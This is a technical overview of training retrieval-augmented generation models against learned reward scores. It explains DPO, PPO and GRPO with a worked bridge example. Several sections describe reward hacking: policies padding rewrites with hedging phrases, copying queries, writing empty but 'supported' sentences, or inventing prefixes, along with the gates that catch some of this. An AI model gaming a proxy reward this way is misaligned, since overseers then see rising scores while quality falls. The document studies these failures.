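# Learned reward models for grounding and faithfulness in retrieval-augmented generation

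## Retrieved evidence, learned scores and how a model is trained against them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives a question together with passages fetched from a document collection or the web, then writes an answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They wanted a system whose knowledge people could inspect and could update by swapping documents rather than retraining the model. Search engines and assistants now answer open questions this way, but the model can still write claims that none of the passages contain.

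One remedy is to train the language model further against a learned score, a number that a second model assigns to a passage or an answer, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The second model may be a reranker, which rates how relevant a passage is to a question; a support checker, which rates whether passages support a sentence; or a preference reward model, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Any model whose score is used this way counts as a reward model, and the language model being trained is the policy.

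### From question to answer

A RAG system starts with a retriever. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each one into a vector ahead of time. When a question $x$ arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector as well, and the retriever ranks every passage $z$ by the inner product of the two:

$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

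The passage vectors are computed before any question arrives, so the search stays fast over millions of passages. But the question and passage never go through one network together, so the comparison between them stays shallow.

A reranker makes up for this by assessing a short list in more detail, which takes longer. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) describes three stages. First, a method that takes little compute, such as the word-matching formula BM25, fetches perhaps a thousand candidates. The reranker then scores each one against the question, and the best ten or fifty go to the model that writes the answer.

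That last model reads the question and the surviving passages as one long input. Lewis and colleagues trained their question encoder and generator jointly, with reference answers as the only supervision. *CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) takes the documents as given and treats only the generator as the policy, a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid q, D)$ over answers $y$ given the question $q$ and documents $D$.

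### Relevance, support, faithfulness and correctness

The following invented example illustrates the differences between four easily confused properties. Someone asks, "Who designed the Ostrey Bridge, and when did it open?" The system retrieves three passages.

- The designer passage: "Ines Falk designed the Ostrey Bridge after winning a public competition."
- The date passage: "The Ostrey Bridge opened to traffic in May 1931."
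- The traffic passage: "The Ostrey Bridge carries some 20,000 vehicles a day across the estuary."

The policy might then write any of five answers.

| Answer | Text | Sentences supported | Gives designer and date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | "Ines Falk designed the Ostrey Bridge after winning a public competition. The Ostrey Bridge opened to traffic in May 1931." | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Own words | "The bridge is the work of Ines Falk. The first vehicles crossed it in the spring of 1931." | 2 of 2 | Yes |
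| Partly unsupported | "Ines Falk designed the bridge, which opened in May 1931. It was then the longest bridge in the country." | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Empty | "The Ostrey Bridge has a designer. It also has an opening date." | 2 of 2 | No |
| Refusal | "The passages do not contain enough information to answer." | Depends on the scoring rule | No |

Relevance is a relation between a passage and the question. All three passages are somewhat relevant because they are about the right bridge, though the traffic passage gives neither fact. A relevance score computed before any answer exists cannot depend on what the policy later writes.

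Support is a relation between passages and a claim. The designer passage is sufficient evidence for "The bridge is the work of Ines Falk", so that claim is grounded. No passage mentions the bridge's length, so the claim about the longest bridge in the country is unsupported, though it might well be true.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the retrieved passages support the claims in an answer, taken together. It does not measure whether the passages are true. If the date passage contained a misprint and the bridge really opened in 1913, the answer copied from it would still be perfectly faithful, but wrong. Tan and colleagues call such responses "faithfully wrong".

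Correctness is agreement with the facts, or in practice with a reference answer. An answer can also be correct without being supported by the retrieved passages. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Lewis and colleagues found that their model correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. It used what it had learned in earlier training, or clues that did not state the answer. A correctness score gives such an answer full marks even when a reader could not trace it to any passage.

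### What a reranker and a support checker compute

The usual reranker is a cross-encoder: a network that takes the question and one passage joined into a single text, so that every word of one can interact with every word of the other. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the score as a linear function of one vector,

$$s(q,d) = W \cdot h(q,d) + b,$$

where $h(q,d)$ is the encoder's output at a special marker placed in front of the joined text, and $W$ and $b$ are learned weights. Many rerankers then squeeze the score into the range from 0 to 1. The reranker in *CoRT* (2020), for instance, applies the sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ and treats the result as its confidence that the passage is relevant.

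Nogueira and Cho trained theirs on questions whose relevant passages human annotators had marked. With $s_j$ now standing for the probability after squeezing, their loss is

$$L = -\sum_{j \in \text{relevant}} \log s_j \; - \sum_{j \in \text{not relevant}} \log (1 - s_j),$$

which pushes the probability towards 1 for marked passages and towards 0 for the others that BM25 had fetched. The improvement in ranking was large. On the evaluation set of MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries, mean reciprocal rank rose from 16.5 with BM25 alone to 35.8. (That measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counts only the top ten, and here runs to 100.)

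Everything in this design serves the order of a list. Double every score, or add five to all the scores for one question, and the list comes out the same. Some training methods do not pin down the level of the score at all. The pairwise margin loss that Roitman describes,

$$L = \max\left(0,\; m - s(q,d^+) + s(q,d^-)\right),$$

asks only that a relevant passage $d^+$ beat an irrelevant one $d^-$ by a margin $m$. Seetharaman, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Cross-Encoder Reranking*, saw the consequence when they trained rerankers of 17 million to one billion parameters. A pairwise objective gave the best ranking at the largest size. Yet a second measure, sensitive to the margins between scores, turned erratic above 150 million parameters, and they conclude that ranking quality can improve while calibration fluctuates. A reward needs more from a score than order within one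 list. If a trainer adds it to other terms or compares it with a fixed threshold, its size matters, and the reranker's makers had little reason to control that.

A support checker has a different interface. It takes passages $P$ and a sentence $y_s$, and returns a probability $g(y_s, P)$ between 0 and 1 that the passages support the sentence. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, count a sentence as supported when this probability reaches a threshold $\kappa$, and define the faithfulness reward of an answer with $n$ sentences as the share that pass:

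$$R(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[g(y_s, P) \ge \kappa\right]$$

Researchers first used such checkers to grade finished answers, and small ones turned out to take little enough compute to serve as rewards. The checker does not receive the question as input, so the empty answer about the bridge scores 1.0, the same as the answer in the policy's own words. It also gives every sentence equal weight, even one that claims nothing. These gaps do limited harm in grading, because nobody wrote the answers to score well on the checker, but training moves the model toward whatever the checker scores highly.

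### Why training needs a learned score at all

The obvious alternative is to have people judge whether the passages support each sentence. Pham and colleagues sample eight answers to each training question. With 5,000 questions and four-sentence answers, a single pass through the data would need 160,000 judgements, each of which requires reading the passages. The answers also change as the policy changes, so each new set would need new judgements.

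String matching costs almost nothing, and it works tolerably when the answer is a name or a number. Tan and colleagues set out the two common rules. A correctness reward of 1 goes to any response that contains the reference answer as an exact substring:

$$R_{\text{acc}} = \mathbf{1}\left[y^* \subseteq y\right]$$

A citation reward measures what fraction of the supporting documents the response cites by their markers. Both this reward and string matching become less reliable as answers get longer. If the reference is "May 1931", string matching gives no credit to an answer that says "the spring of 1931" but full credit to "It did not open in May 1931". It also gives full credit to an answer that contains the reference and adds an unsupported claim, because it doesn't check the rest of the answer. The citation reward checks that a marker is present, but not whether the cited document supports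 the sentence, and Tan and colleagues add that formatting errors make it very noisy. A learned score can in principle take meaning into account.

### Choosing among finished answers: best-of-n

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy. The policy generates $n$ answers to one question, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score, $\arg\max_j r_j$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that researchers often report best-of-n sampling as a baseline for trained policies. Fine-tuning the policy on the highest-scoring answers turns it into a training method called rejection sampling.

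In this literature, "reranking" can mean reordering passages by relevance before generation, or reordering answers by support or preference after generation, as best-of-n does. The two kinds use different inputs and could fail independently. In the bridge example, a passage reranker might drop the date passage in favour of the traffic passage, and an answer reranker using $R(y)$ could not choose between the copied, own-words and empty answers, because all three score 1.0.

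### The KL penalty

Changing the policy raises a new difficulty, which is that it may drift a long way from the competent model it started as. Most methods therefore maximise the reward minus a charge for distance:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the whole prompt (the question plus the passages), $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the model that training starts from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers the policy writes. In practice, a program estimates it by sampling an answer and taking the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. An answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference adds about $2.3\beta$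 to the penalty.

The problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the answer's reward divided by $\beta$, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the reference model assigns two answers equal probability, and one scores 1.0 and the other 0.75, the first becomes about 1.3 times as likely as the second with $\beta = 1$, and about 12 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$. So $\beta$ controls how strongly small differences in score affect the policy, but it doesn't correct those differences when they are wrong. The penalty for a given shift in probability is the same whether the answers that become more likely are actually better or only score higher.

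### Training on pairs: DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same solution without sampling during training. It needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen ($y_c$) and one rejected ($y_r$). Write $\Delta(y)$ for the log-probability that the policy gives an answer $y$, minus the log-probability that the reference gives it. Rearranging the formula above expresses the reward as $\beta\,\Delta(y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

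$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big)$$

At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so $\Delta$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly produce the largest updates.

A support checker can supply the preference pairs for DPO. Pham and colleagues describe the rule, which prefers the answer with the higher $R$. In the bridge example, the own-words answer beats the partly unsupported one, 1.0 to 0.5, which makes a sensible pair. The empty answer also beats the partly unsupported one by the same margin, which makes a less sensible pair. DPO is simple and takes little compute, but the pairs usually come from a fixed dataset, so nothing scores the answers the policy learns to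 write during training. Lambert also points out that the loss depends only on the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's, so the probability of both can fall while text that appears in neither becomes more likely.

### Training on the policy's own answers: PPO

Reinforcement learning methods sample answers from the current policy, score them, and raise or lower the probability of each answer. The advantage $A$, which measures how much better or worse an outcome was than expected, determines the size and sign of each change. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) estimates the expected outcome with a value model, another copy of the language model that learns to predict the reward still to come at every token (a word or piece of a word).

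PPO also limits the size of a step. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. PPO maximises

$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\right),$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ inside the stated range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with positive advantage gains probability until it is 1.2 times as likely as before, at which point its gradient becomes zero. A token with negative advantage stops losing probability at 0.8 times. The clip restrains each update relative to the last batch, and the KL penalty restrains the whole run relative to the starting model. PPO implementations traditionally subtract that penalty from the reward itself.

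### Comparing answers within a group: GRPO

The value model is expensive to store and hard to train. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, drops it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the replacement: sample a group of $G$ answers to the same question and let the group's own average serve as the expectation. Each answer's advantage is its standardised reward,

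$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \delta},$$

where the tiny constant $\delta$, which many implementations add, prevents division by zero. The rest resembles PPO, with the same clipped ratio, although GRPO normally puts the KL penalty into the loss as a separate term.

Suppose the policy writes four new answers to the bridge question, each four sentences long, and the checker accepts two, three, four and three sentences respectively. The rewards are 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.75. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the method's standard deviation depends on a convention. Here, dividing the summed squared deviations by $G$ gives 0.177, and dividing by $G-1$ gives 0.204.

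| Reward | Minus the mean | Advantage (dividing by $G$) | Advantage (dividing by $G-1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −1.41 | −1.22 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | +0.25 | +1.41 | +1.22 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The update makes every token of the top answer more likely and every token of the bottom answer less likely, including those in the bottom answer's two supported sentences. The answers at 0.75 each contain an unsupported sentence, but their score equals the group average, so they don't change the policy except through the KL term. The same would be true of all four answers if each had scored 1.0.

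Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in learned scores. If the rewards were instead 0.74, 0.75, 0.76 and 0.75, the advantages would be the same, apart from the effect of $\delta$. A difference of 0.01, which may be pure noise in a learned score, would then affect training as much as a difference of 0.25. Differences this small can occur when the reward is a raw probability from a checker or reranker, but not when it is the share of sentences in a short answer that pass a threshold. Lambert discusses a variant called Dr. GRPO that removes the division, which would give the original group advantages of −0.25, 0, +0.25 and 0. However, it gives less weight to rare successes on hard questions, where only one or two answers in a group succeed.

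Answer length also affects the update. Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a shorter answer gets a larger share of the update. In Lambert's example with equal advantages, each token receives a gradient of 0.25 in a four-token answer and 0.14 in a seven-token answer.

### The score as a stand-in

All of these methods aim to increase the reward model's score, without access to the quality it stands for. Lambert describes the learned reward as a proxy that is at best correlated with the quality people want. A good correlation is enough under light optimization, but heavy optimization pushes the policy toward answers whose scores don't match their quality, and the score can keep rising after quality has begun to fall.

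The bridge answers show how easy that might be. A policy trained on $R(y)$ can reach 1.0 by correctly stating facts in its own words, by copying the passages, or by merely stating that the bridge has a designer, and the reward curve would look the same in all three cases. Telling them apart requires a held-out evaluator, a judge that is not used in training. Pham and colleagues use one from a different model family than the checker that supplies their reward, and they separately track copying, empty sentences, refusals and length.

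## Relevance scores as rewards for queries and retrieved passages

A relevance score fits most naturally as a reward when the policy writes search queries. A search engine fetches passages for each query, and a reranker rates them against the question, as it was trained to do. The simplest version requires no relevance labels or reference answers. These methods differ in what the scorer reads, which matters a great deal for gaming. Some scorers read only the user's question and text from the collection, while others also read text that the policy wrote.

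### Preference labels from an off-the-shelf reranker

In *RaFe*, Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to rewrite questions before a search. People often phrase a question in words that useful pages don't contain, so a better phrasing can find passages that the original misses. The hard part is telling which rewrite is better. Mao and colleagues used a publicly available reranker for this, whereas earlier methods relied on passages marked as relevant or on whether the final answer was correct.

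For a question $q$, the policy writes a rewrite $q'$, and the search engine returns a set of passages $D'$. The reranker $M_r$ scores each passage against the original question, and the mean becomes the score of the rewrite:

$$S(q,q') = \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{d' \in D'} M_r(q,d')$$

Using $q$ rather than $q'$ inside the sum discourages rewrites that drift from the user's question. Such a rewrite retrieves passages relevant to a different question, and these score poorly against the original. In one example, a model trained only to imitate existing rewrites changed a question asking which athlete into one asking which competition, while the model trained on reranker feedback still asked about the athlete.

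Mao and colleagues labeled a rewrite good if its score $S$ was above the average over all the training examples, and bad otherwise. They trained on these labels with DPO or with a related method called KTO, which needs only a label for each rewrite instead of a pair of rewrites. They also ran PPO with the score, computed during training, as the reward.

A single threshold for all questions is crude because a reranker's scores can be higher for some questions than for others. All the rewrites of an easy question may score above the threshold, and none of the rewrites of a hard one. DPO then gets no pairs from either question, and KTO's labels partly reflect how hard the question is.

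The mean has its own weakness, because it does not penalize redundant passages. Suppose one rewrite of the bridge question fetches the designer, date and traffic passages, which score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, for a mean of 0.7. Another fetches three near-copies of the designer passage, which score 0.9 each. The second rewrite gets the higher reward, although none of its passages gives the opening date.

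Even so, the labels tracked retrieval quality. Of the top five passages fetched by rewrites labeled good, 46.1% contained the correct answer, against 41.4% for the original questions and 30.7% for rewrites labeled bad. The gains in answer quality were smaller, and replacing the question with a rewrite barely helped. The best results came from pooling the passages found by the original question and two rewrites, reranking them and keeping five. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one page, this raised exact-match accuracy from 43.2% to 46.8%. But a rewriter trained only by imitation reached 45.8% in the same setting, so the reranker's feedback added about one point, and the extra searches probably account for most of the rest.

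The stronger argument for the method is its speed. Labelling 30,000 examples took 0.67 hours with the reranker and 78 hours with a language model whose answers to the questions served as feedback. The reranker's labels also gave slightly better results in seven of eight comparisons.

### Rewarding every search

Some questions need several searches, each depending on what the last one found. For example, to decide which of two films had the older director, a system must first find out who directed them. *R3-RAG* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy that alternates between reasoning and searching, up to five times, and then answers. The policy was first trained to imitate 51,254 worked examples from a stronger model, then trained with PPO on 8,192 HotpotQA questions.

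After each search, a language model reads the original question and the retrieved documents, and rates the documents' relevance from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This rating is a reward for the search. The final answer earns a further reward of 1 if it passes a string match or a judging model approves it. Search calls written in the required format also earn a reward.

If the system simply added these up, a policy could earn a good total by fetching relevant passages and then answering badly. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the reward at each step $s_j$ by a factor that depends on how the whole attempt $T$ turned out:

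$$r^*(s_j) = r(s_j)\cdot \lambda(T)$$

The factor is positive when the final answer is correct. It is negative when the answer is wrong or never arrives.

For example, if relevance scores are multiplied by 1 when the answer is correct and by −1 when it is wrong, three searches rated 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 earn 1.9 in total for a correct answer and lose 1.9 for a wrong one. This removes the incentive to collect relevance for its own sake, but a policy that finds the right passages and then misreads them is penalized most for its best searches. The search rated 0.9 loses 0.9, while the one rated 0.2 loses only 0.2. A factor of zero for wrong answers would have withheld the reward without penalizing the searches.

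With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, the trained system averaged 52.6% accuracy on three sets of multi-step questions, with a language model judging the answers. The same model scored 48.0% after imitation alone, and the best hand-designed search routine scored 36.7%. An ablation on two of the sets separates the effects of the rewards.

| Training of the Llama model | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Mean |
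|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance and outcome rewards | 61.0 | 32.2 | 46.6 |
| Outcome reward without relevance | 59.0 | 31.4 | 45.2 |
| No reinforcement learning | 53.7 | 29.6 | 41.6 |

The relevance reward added 1.4 points, and the outcome reward added 3.6. Li and colleagues also cite their lead over ReSearch, a similar system that trains on outcomes alone, as evidence for their reward design. That comparison is much weaker evidence, because their Qwen model had already reached 49.2% through imitation alone, while the better ReSearch model finished at 50.4%.

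All of these figures measure correctness. A policy can earn both rewards in full by making a relevant but insufficient search and then producing the correct answer from its earlier training. Other systems apply faithfulness rewards to the reasoning steps.

### When the policy's own text reaches the scorer

In the two systems above, the policy can raise its relevance score only by fetching different passages. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the policy can raise its score more directly. The system rewrites queries for TikTok's video search. It is not RAG, because no model writes an answer, but the reward works similarly and its failure is unusually well documented.

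The rewriter receives a query and the last video the user watched. Nobody can say what the ideal rewrite would be, so the relevance model that already ranks videos in the live product supplies the reward. It takes a rewrite $\tilde q$ and a video, and returns a score between 0 and 1. For each training query the system scores the rewrite against three groups of videos: ones that users tended to click, ones they tended to ignore, and five random ones. Let $S_{\text{pos}}$, $S_{\text{neg}}$ and $S_{\text{rand}}$ be the average scores of these groups, with the first two weighted by how often users clicked or ignored each video. The reward is

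$$r_{\text{base}} = \mathrm{clip}\left[\frac{S_{\text{pos}}^{\,1.1}}{S_{\text{neg}}}\left(\frac{S_{\text{pos}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{0.05}\right],$$

where the clip function keeps the result between 0.05 and 20. A rewrite does well if it makes clicked videos look more relevant than ignored ones. The formula multiplies and divides because the live ranking system also multiplies relevance into its final score, and Wen and colleagues wanted training to match use.

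For each query, the policy samples 30 rewrites, and the two best and two worst make up to four preference pairs. When plain DPO was trained on these pairs, the log-probability of the preferred rewrites fell from −20 to −100 over 10,000 steps. Lambert warns about this failure, in which both sides of a pair become less likely. Adding two loss terms that directly favour the preferred rewrite prevented the drop.

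During a pilot, the reward measures improved from week to week, but the rewrites also grew longer, and a sharply rising share of them hit the length limit (30 tokens in the deployed system). Wen and colleagues traced this to two weaknesses in the reward.

One was a mild bias in the relevance model toward shared words. The policy had learned to add hedging phrases naming several things the user might mean. In the bridge example, "Ostrey Bridge designer" might become "Ostrey Bridge designer or architect, opening date, history or traffic". Clicked videos usually covered more of these possibilities than ignored videos did, so hedging raised $S_{\text{pos}}$ and left $S_{\text{neg}}$ almost unchanged. By the formula, a 10% rise in $S_{\text{pos}}$ alone increases the reward by about 12%.

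The length limit made the problem worse because the relevance model received only the tokens within the limit, as it does in the live product. A rewrite that broke off mid-phrase could therefore score as well as one that ended properly.

The remedy was a penalty with a part for each weakness:

$$r = r_{\text{base}}\cdot \min\left(\frac{25}{L},\,1\right)^{0.05}\cdot 0.98^{\,c}$$

Here $L$ is the length in tokens, and $c$ is 1 if the limit cut the rewrite off and 0 otherwise. The penalty takes about 3% of the reward from a 30-token rewrite that hits the limit, so a hedge that raises $S_{\text{pos}}$ by 3% and changes nothing else would still offset it. Wen and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty small, reasoning that small penalties add up when a policy's whole output drifts toward long rewrites. They tested the penalty by training two models on the same week of data.

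| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| Average score on clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share of rewrites that hit the limit | 0.82 | 0.38 |

Shorter rewrites alone could explain most of the small rise in the full reward, because it includes the penalty. The score on clicked videos, which excludes the penalty, also rose, but it comes from the same relevance model that the policy had been exploiting. More than a third of rewrites still hit the limit.

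The more lasting change was an automatic promotion gate. Every week the system trains a new candidate and compares it with the deployed rewriter on the following week's logs. The candidate replaces the deployed one only if three reward measures all improve and four stability measures stay within set bounds. The stability measures are the average length, the share of rewrites that hit the length limit, and how concentrated and how probable the model's token choices are. Over five months the gate promoted 16 of 20 candidates. It rejected three for stability violations and one because its main reward fell.

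In those three cases the reward measures were flat, so the gate caught drift rather than a second case of hacking. The gate also monitors only symptoms that someone anticipated. A policy that replaced useful words with ones the relevance model scores higher, without changing the length, could pass every check. Tests on live users give more independent evidence. Wen and colleagues report that people had to reword their searches significantly less often with the rewriter in place, and the reward formula doesn't include that behaviour.

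### A policy that copies the question

Besides hedging, a query writer can fail by returning the original query unchanged. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a rewriter trained with GRPO tended to do this under the prompts and rewards of earlier work. The reward was NDCG@10, which measures from 0 to 1 how close to the top of the first ten results the marked relevant passages appear, rather than a score from a learned relevance model.

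Copying the original query was a safe choice for the policy. On HotpotQA the original queries scored 0.663, while an untrained 4-billion-parameter model's rewrites averaged 0.637, so most attempts at rewriting lowered the reward. An earlier prompt had also included an instruction to keep the query if the policy could find nothing better.

Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the label fits loosely. The metric is accurate about how well a copied query retrieves passages, but the policy has stopped exploring. They tried two remedies in a version of their system that also rewards the choice of rewriting strategy. A prompt urging changes raised the share of modified queries from 51% to 95%, and NDCG@10 from 0.671 to 0.694. Subtracting 0.02 from the reward of every exact copy then raised the share to 99.8%, but NDCG@10 fell slightly to 0.692. So the improvement came from the prompt,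 and the penalty probably forced changes to some queries that were already fine.

CoRe does the opposite and makes the user's own query the preferred training example when it beats every sampled rewrite by a set margin. This rule seems more sensible if the aim is better retrieval rather than more rewriting. The incentive to copy the user's query would also exist under a reranker's reward, since a copy retrieves the same passages and so earns the same score as the original.

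### Guarding against one reranker's preferences

Rewarding a policy with a single reranker also risks teaching it that reranker's quirks. In *QReason* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes reasoning about what a relevant passage would contain, and a fixed reranker receives this text along with the question. The main reward is the NDCG@10 of the reranker's resulting order. A phrase that happens to improve this reranker's order would earn a reward even if it had little to do with the evidence. *QReason* includes a check against this.

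The check compares the reasoning with the $N$ passages that the dataset marks as relevant. A judge model decides for each marked passage $p_i$ whether the reasoning $q'$ is relevant to it, and the share that pass enters the reward:

$$r = \text{NDCG@10} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{is\_rel}(q',p_i)$$

Zhang and colleagues tried weights $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.5 and got the best results at 0.6. A moderate weight helped, but a large one pulled training away from ranking.

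On BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that require reasoning, one reranker scored 32.75 out of 100 with the original questions and 35.18 with the policy's reasoning added. Removing the check lowered the score to 33.85, erasing more than half of the gain. The check is therefore useful, but the ablation covers only one reranker and can't show that the check works by preventing overfitting. Results with two other rerankers are more informative on that point. The full method improved their scores by 1.05 and 1.44 points, while rewrites from GPT-4 lowered one of them by 2.61. Unlike the original reranker-feedback method, Zhang and colleagues' method requires marked passages.

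### Pairing relevance with a factual check

The policies so far write queries or reasoning about queries, which no reader would treat as evidence. Errors matter more when a policy adds text to the passages themselves, because a reader could treat that text as evidence. In *ConTra*, Hou and Chen (2026) trained small language models to write a short prefix for each passage before it enters the search index. Splitting a company report into passages can separate a table from the heading that names the company and year, and a prefix can restore this context for both the search engine and the reranker.

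The reward for a prefix has four terms:

$$R = R_{\text{emb}} + R_{\text{rank}} + R_{\text{fact}} + R_{\text{len}}$$

The first term is the increase in vector similarity between the passage and a training query when the prefix is added. The second is the corresponding increase in the reranker's raw score $z$, where $p \,\|\, c$ means the prefix $p$ joined to the passage $c$:

$$R_{\text{rank}} = 0.025\,\tanh\big(z(q,\,p \,\|\, c) - z(q,\,c)\big)$$

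Subtracting the score of the bare passage means that a prefix is rewarded only for how much it raises the score. Raw reranker scores can change sharply with small changes in wording, so the tanh function limits extreme jumps.

Both relevance terms can reward invention. If a query concerns one executive's decision, putting that executive's name in front of a passage about somebody else raises the vector similarity and the reranker's score alike. Hou and Chen therefore have a separate model read the surrounding source text and estimate the probability $s$ that the source supports the prefix and that the prefix describes this particular passage. Low values cost the policy reward:

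$$R_{\text{fact}} = -0.25\,\frac{\max(0.75 - s,\;0)}{0.75}$$

At $s = 0.45$ the penalty is 0.10, four times the maximum reward from the reranker term. Raising $s$ above 0.75 earns no further reward. Hou and Chen set this ceiling because rewarding further certainty would favour safe truisms, the same weakness that gave the empty bridge answer a perfect support score.

Removing the factual check raised the error rate from 4.5% to 16.0% in a manual audit of prefixes that the 2-billion-parameter model wrote for 200 passages. The final NDCG@10 fell only from 0.853 to 0.830, and for the smaller and larger models the vector-search score rose without the check. Someone who monitored only vector search would have concluded that these prefixes were improving. Since people did the audit, the result doesn't depend on the model that supplied the factual reward.

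The last term, $R_{\text{len}}$, penalises every token beyond 16, up to a maximum of 0.2. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter model's prefixes grew from 18 tokens to 239 on average, and final NDCG@10 fell from 0.847 to 0.708. Because the reward scored each passage on its own, a long prefix full of background about the document scored well. In a real index, neighbouring passages then contained the same background and competed for the same queries. As in the video-search incident, though by a different mechanism, training favoured longer text because more words match more queries.

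Removing the reranker's term lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's score from 0.853 to 0.732, mostly because of a sharp drop on one of eight datasets, but barely affected the larger model's score.

A relevance reward must also vary across samples for a model to learn from it. Hou and Chen kept only 5,760 of 100,000 candidate training pairs, partly by requiring that sampled prefixes differ enough in reward. During training, they also replaced any group whose members all scored the same, because every answer in such a group has an advantage of zero.

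Even when a reward signal works, there may be little left for it to improve. *RE3RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) built a reranker from two models, a writer that produces reasoning about the candidate passages and a scorer that uses this text to score them. Training the writer with reinforcement learning brought no notable gain over training the scorer alone. An approximate gradient that carries the ranking loss back through the written text worked better, but it improved the share of relevant passages in the top three by only 0.35 percentage points over training the scorer alone. Reinforcement learning therefore probably had little room to improve the ranking.

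### Training the reranker, or giving its output to the model

RRPO, DynamicRAG and CoSearch work in the reverse direction, using the quality of the resulting answers to train the reranker. This is useful because a passage that people mark as relevant may not help a particular model answer. But the reranker learns which passages lead to good answers, and these need not be the passages that support them. If the model has already memorized who designed the Ostrey Bridge, the traffic passage may be enough for it to produce the right name, and the reranker is rewarded for choosing that passage.

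Another option is to include the reranker's output in the answering model's prompt, as Verbal-R3 does. A misleading rating in a prompt affects the answer to that prompt, whereas using ratings as rewards changes the model's weights, so a systematic error in the ratings can carry over to questions that the reranker never scored.

### Why a relevant passage may not support the claim

The bridge example shows why it would be a mistake to reward a policy for written answers that a reranker scores highly. A trainer could do this by putting each sentence of an answer where the reranker expects a query and scoring it against the retrieved passages.

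| Sentence in the answer | Most relevant passage | Relation to the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in May 1931." | Date passage | Supports it |
| "The bridge opened in May 1913." | Date passage | Contradicts it |
| "It was then the longest bridge in the country." | Any of the three | Leaves it open |
| "The Ostrey Bridge has a designer." | Designer passage | Supports it, but the sentence is empty |

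A passage that refutes a claim is as relevant to it as one that supports it. Someone checking the claim that a bridge opened in 1913 would most want to see a passage giving a different opening date, because it refutes the claim. A good reranker should therefore give that claim and passage a high score. Wang and colleagues rely on the same fact when they turn claims into neutral questions so that a search can return both supporting and refuting passages.

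The unsupported sentence about the longest bridge has a similar advantage. It concerns the right bridge, so a passage about the Ostrey Bridge is more relevant to it than almost anything else in the collection. It might score somewhat lower than a sentence that restates the passage, but a policy under training could make up the difference by repeating the bridge's name or borrowing a phrase from a passage, without removing the false claim.

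Scoring the answer against the question instead of the passages does not help detect invented details, because the score doesn't depend on the passages. For a question about who designed the bridge and when it opened, "Ines Falk designed the bridge, which opened in May 1913" scores highly whether or not the passages support the date.

Adding up relevance over several passages also fails because a high average can hide missing information. The three near-copies of the designer passage would score well as a set, but they would not support any date the policy then wrote.

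Some of a reranker's faults are errors that better training might reduce. Rerankers misjudge text outside their training domain, and Hou and Chen found settings where giving the reranker more candidates made the final ranking worse. But the gap between relevance and support would remain even if the reranker made no errors, because it comes from what the model learned to predict. Nogueira and Cho trained theirs on questions paired with relevant and irrelevant passages, and a question makes no claim that a passage could contradict. Training a model to recognise support requires examples that pair an on-topic passage with a wrong sentence.

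## Support checkers as rewards for written answers

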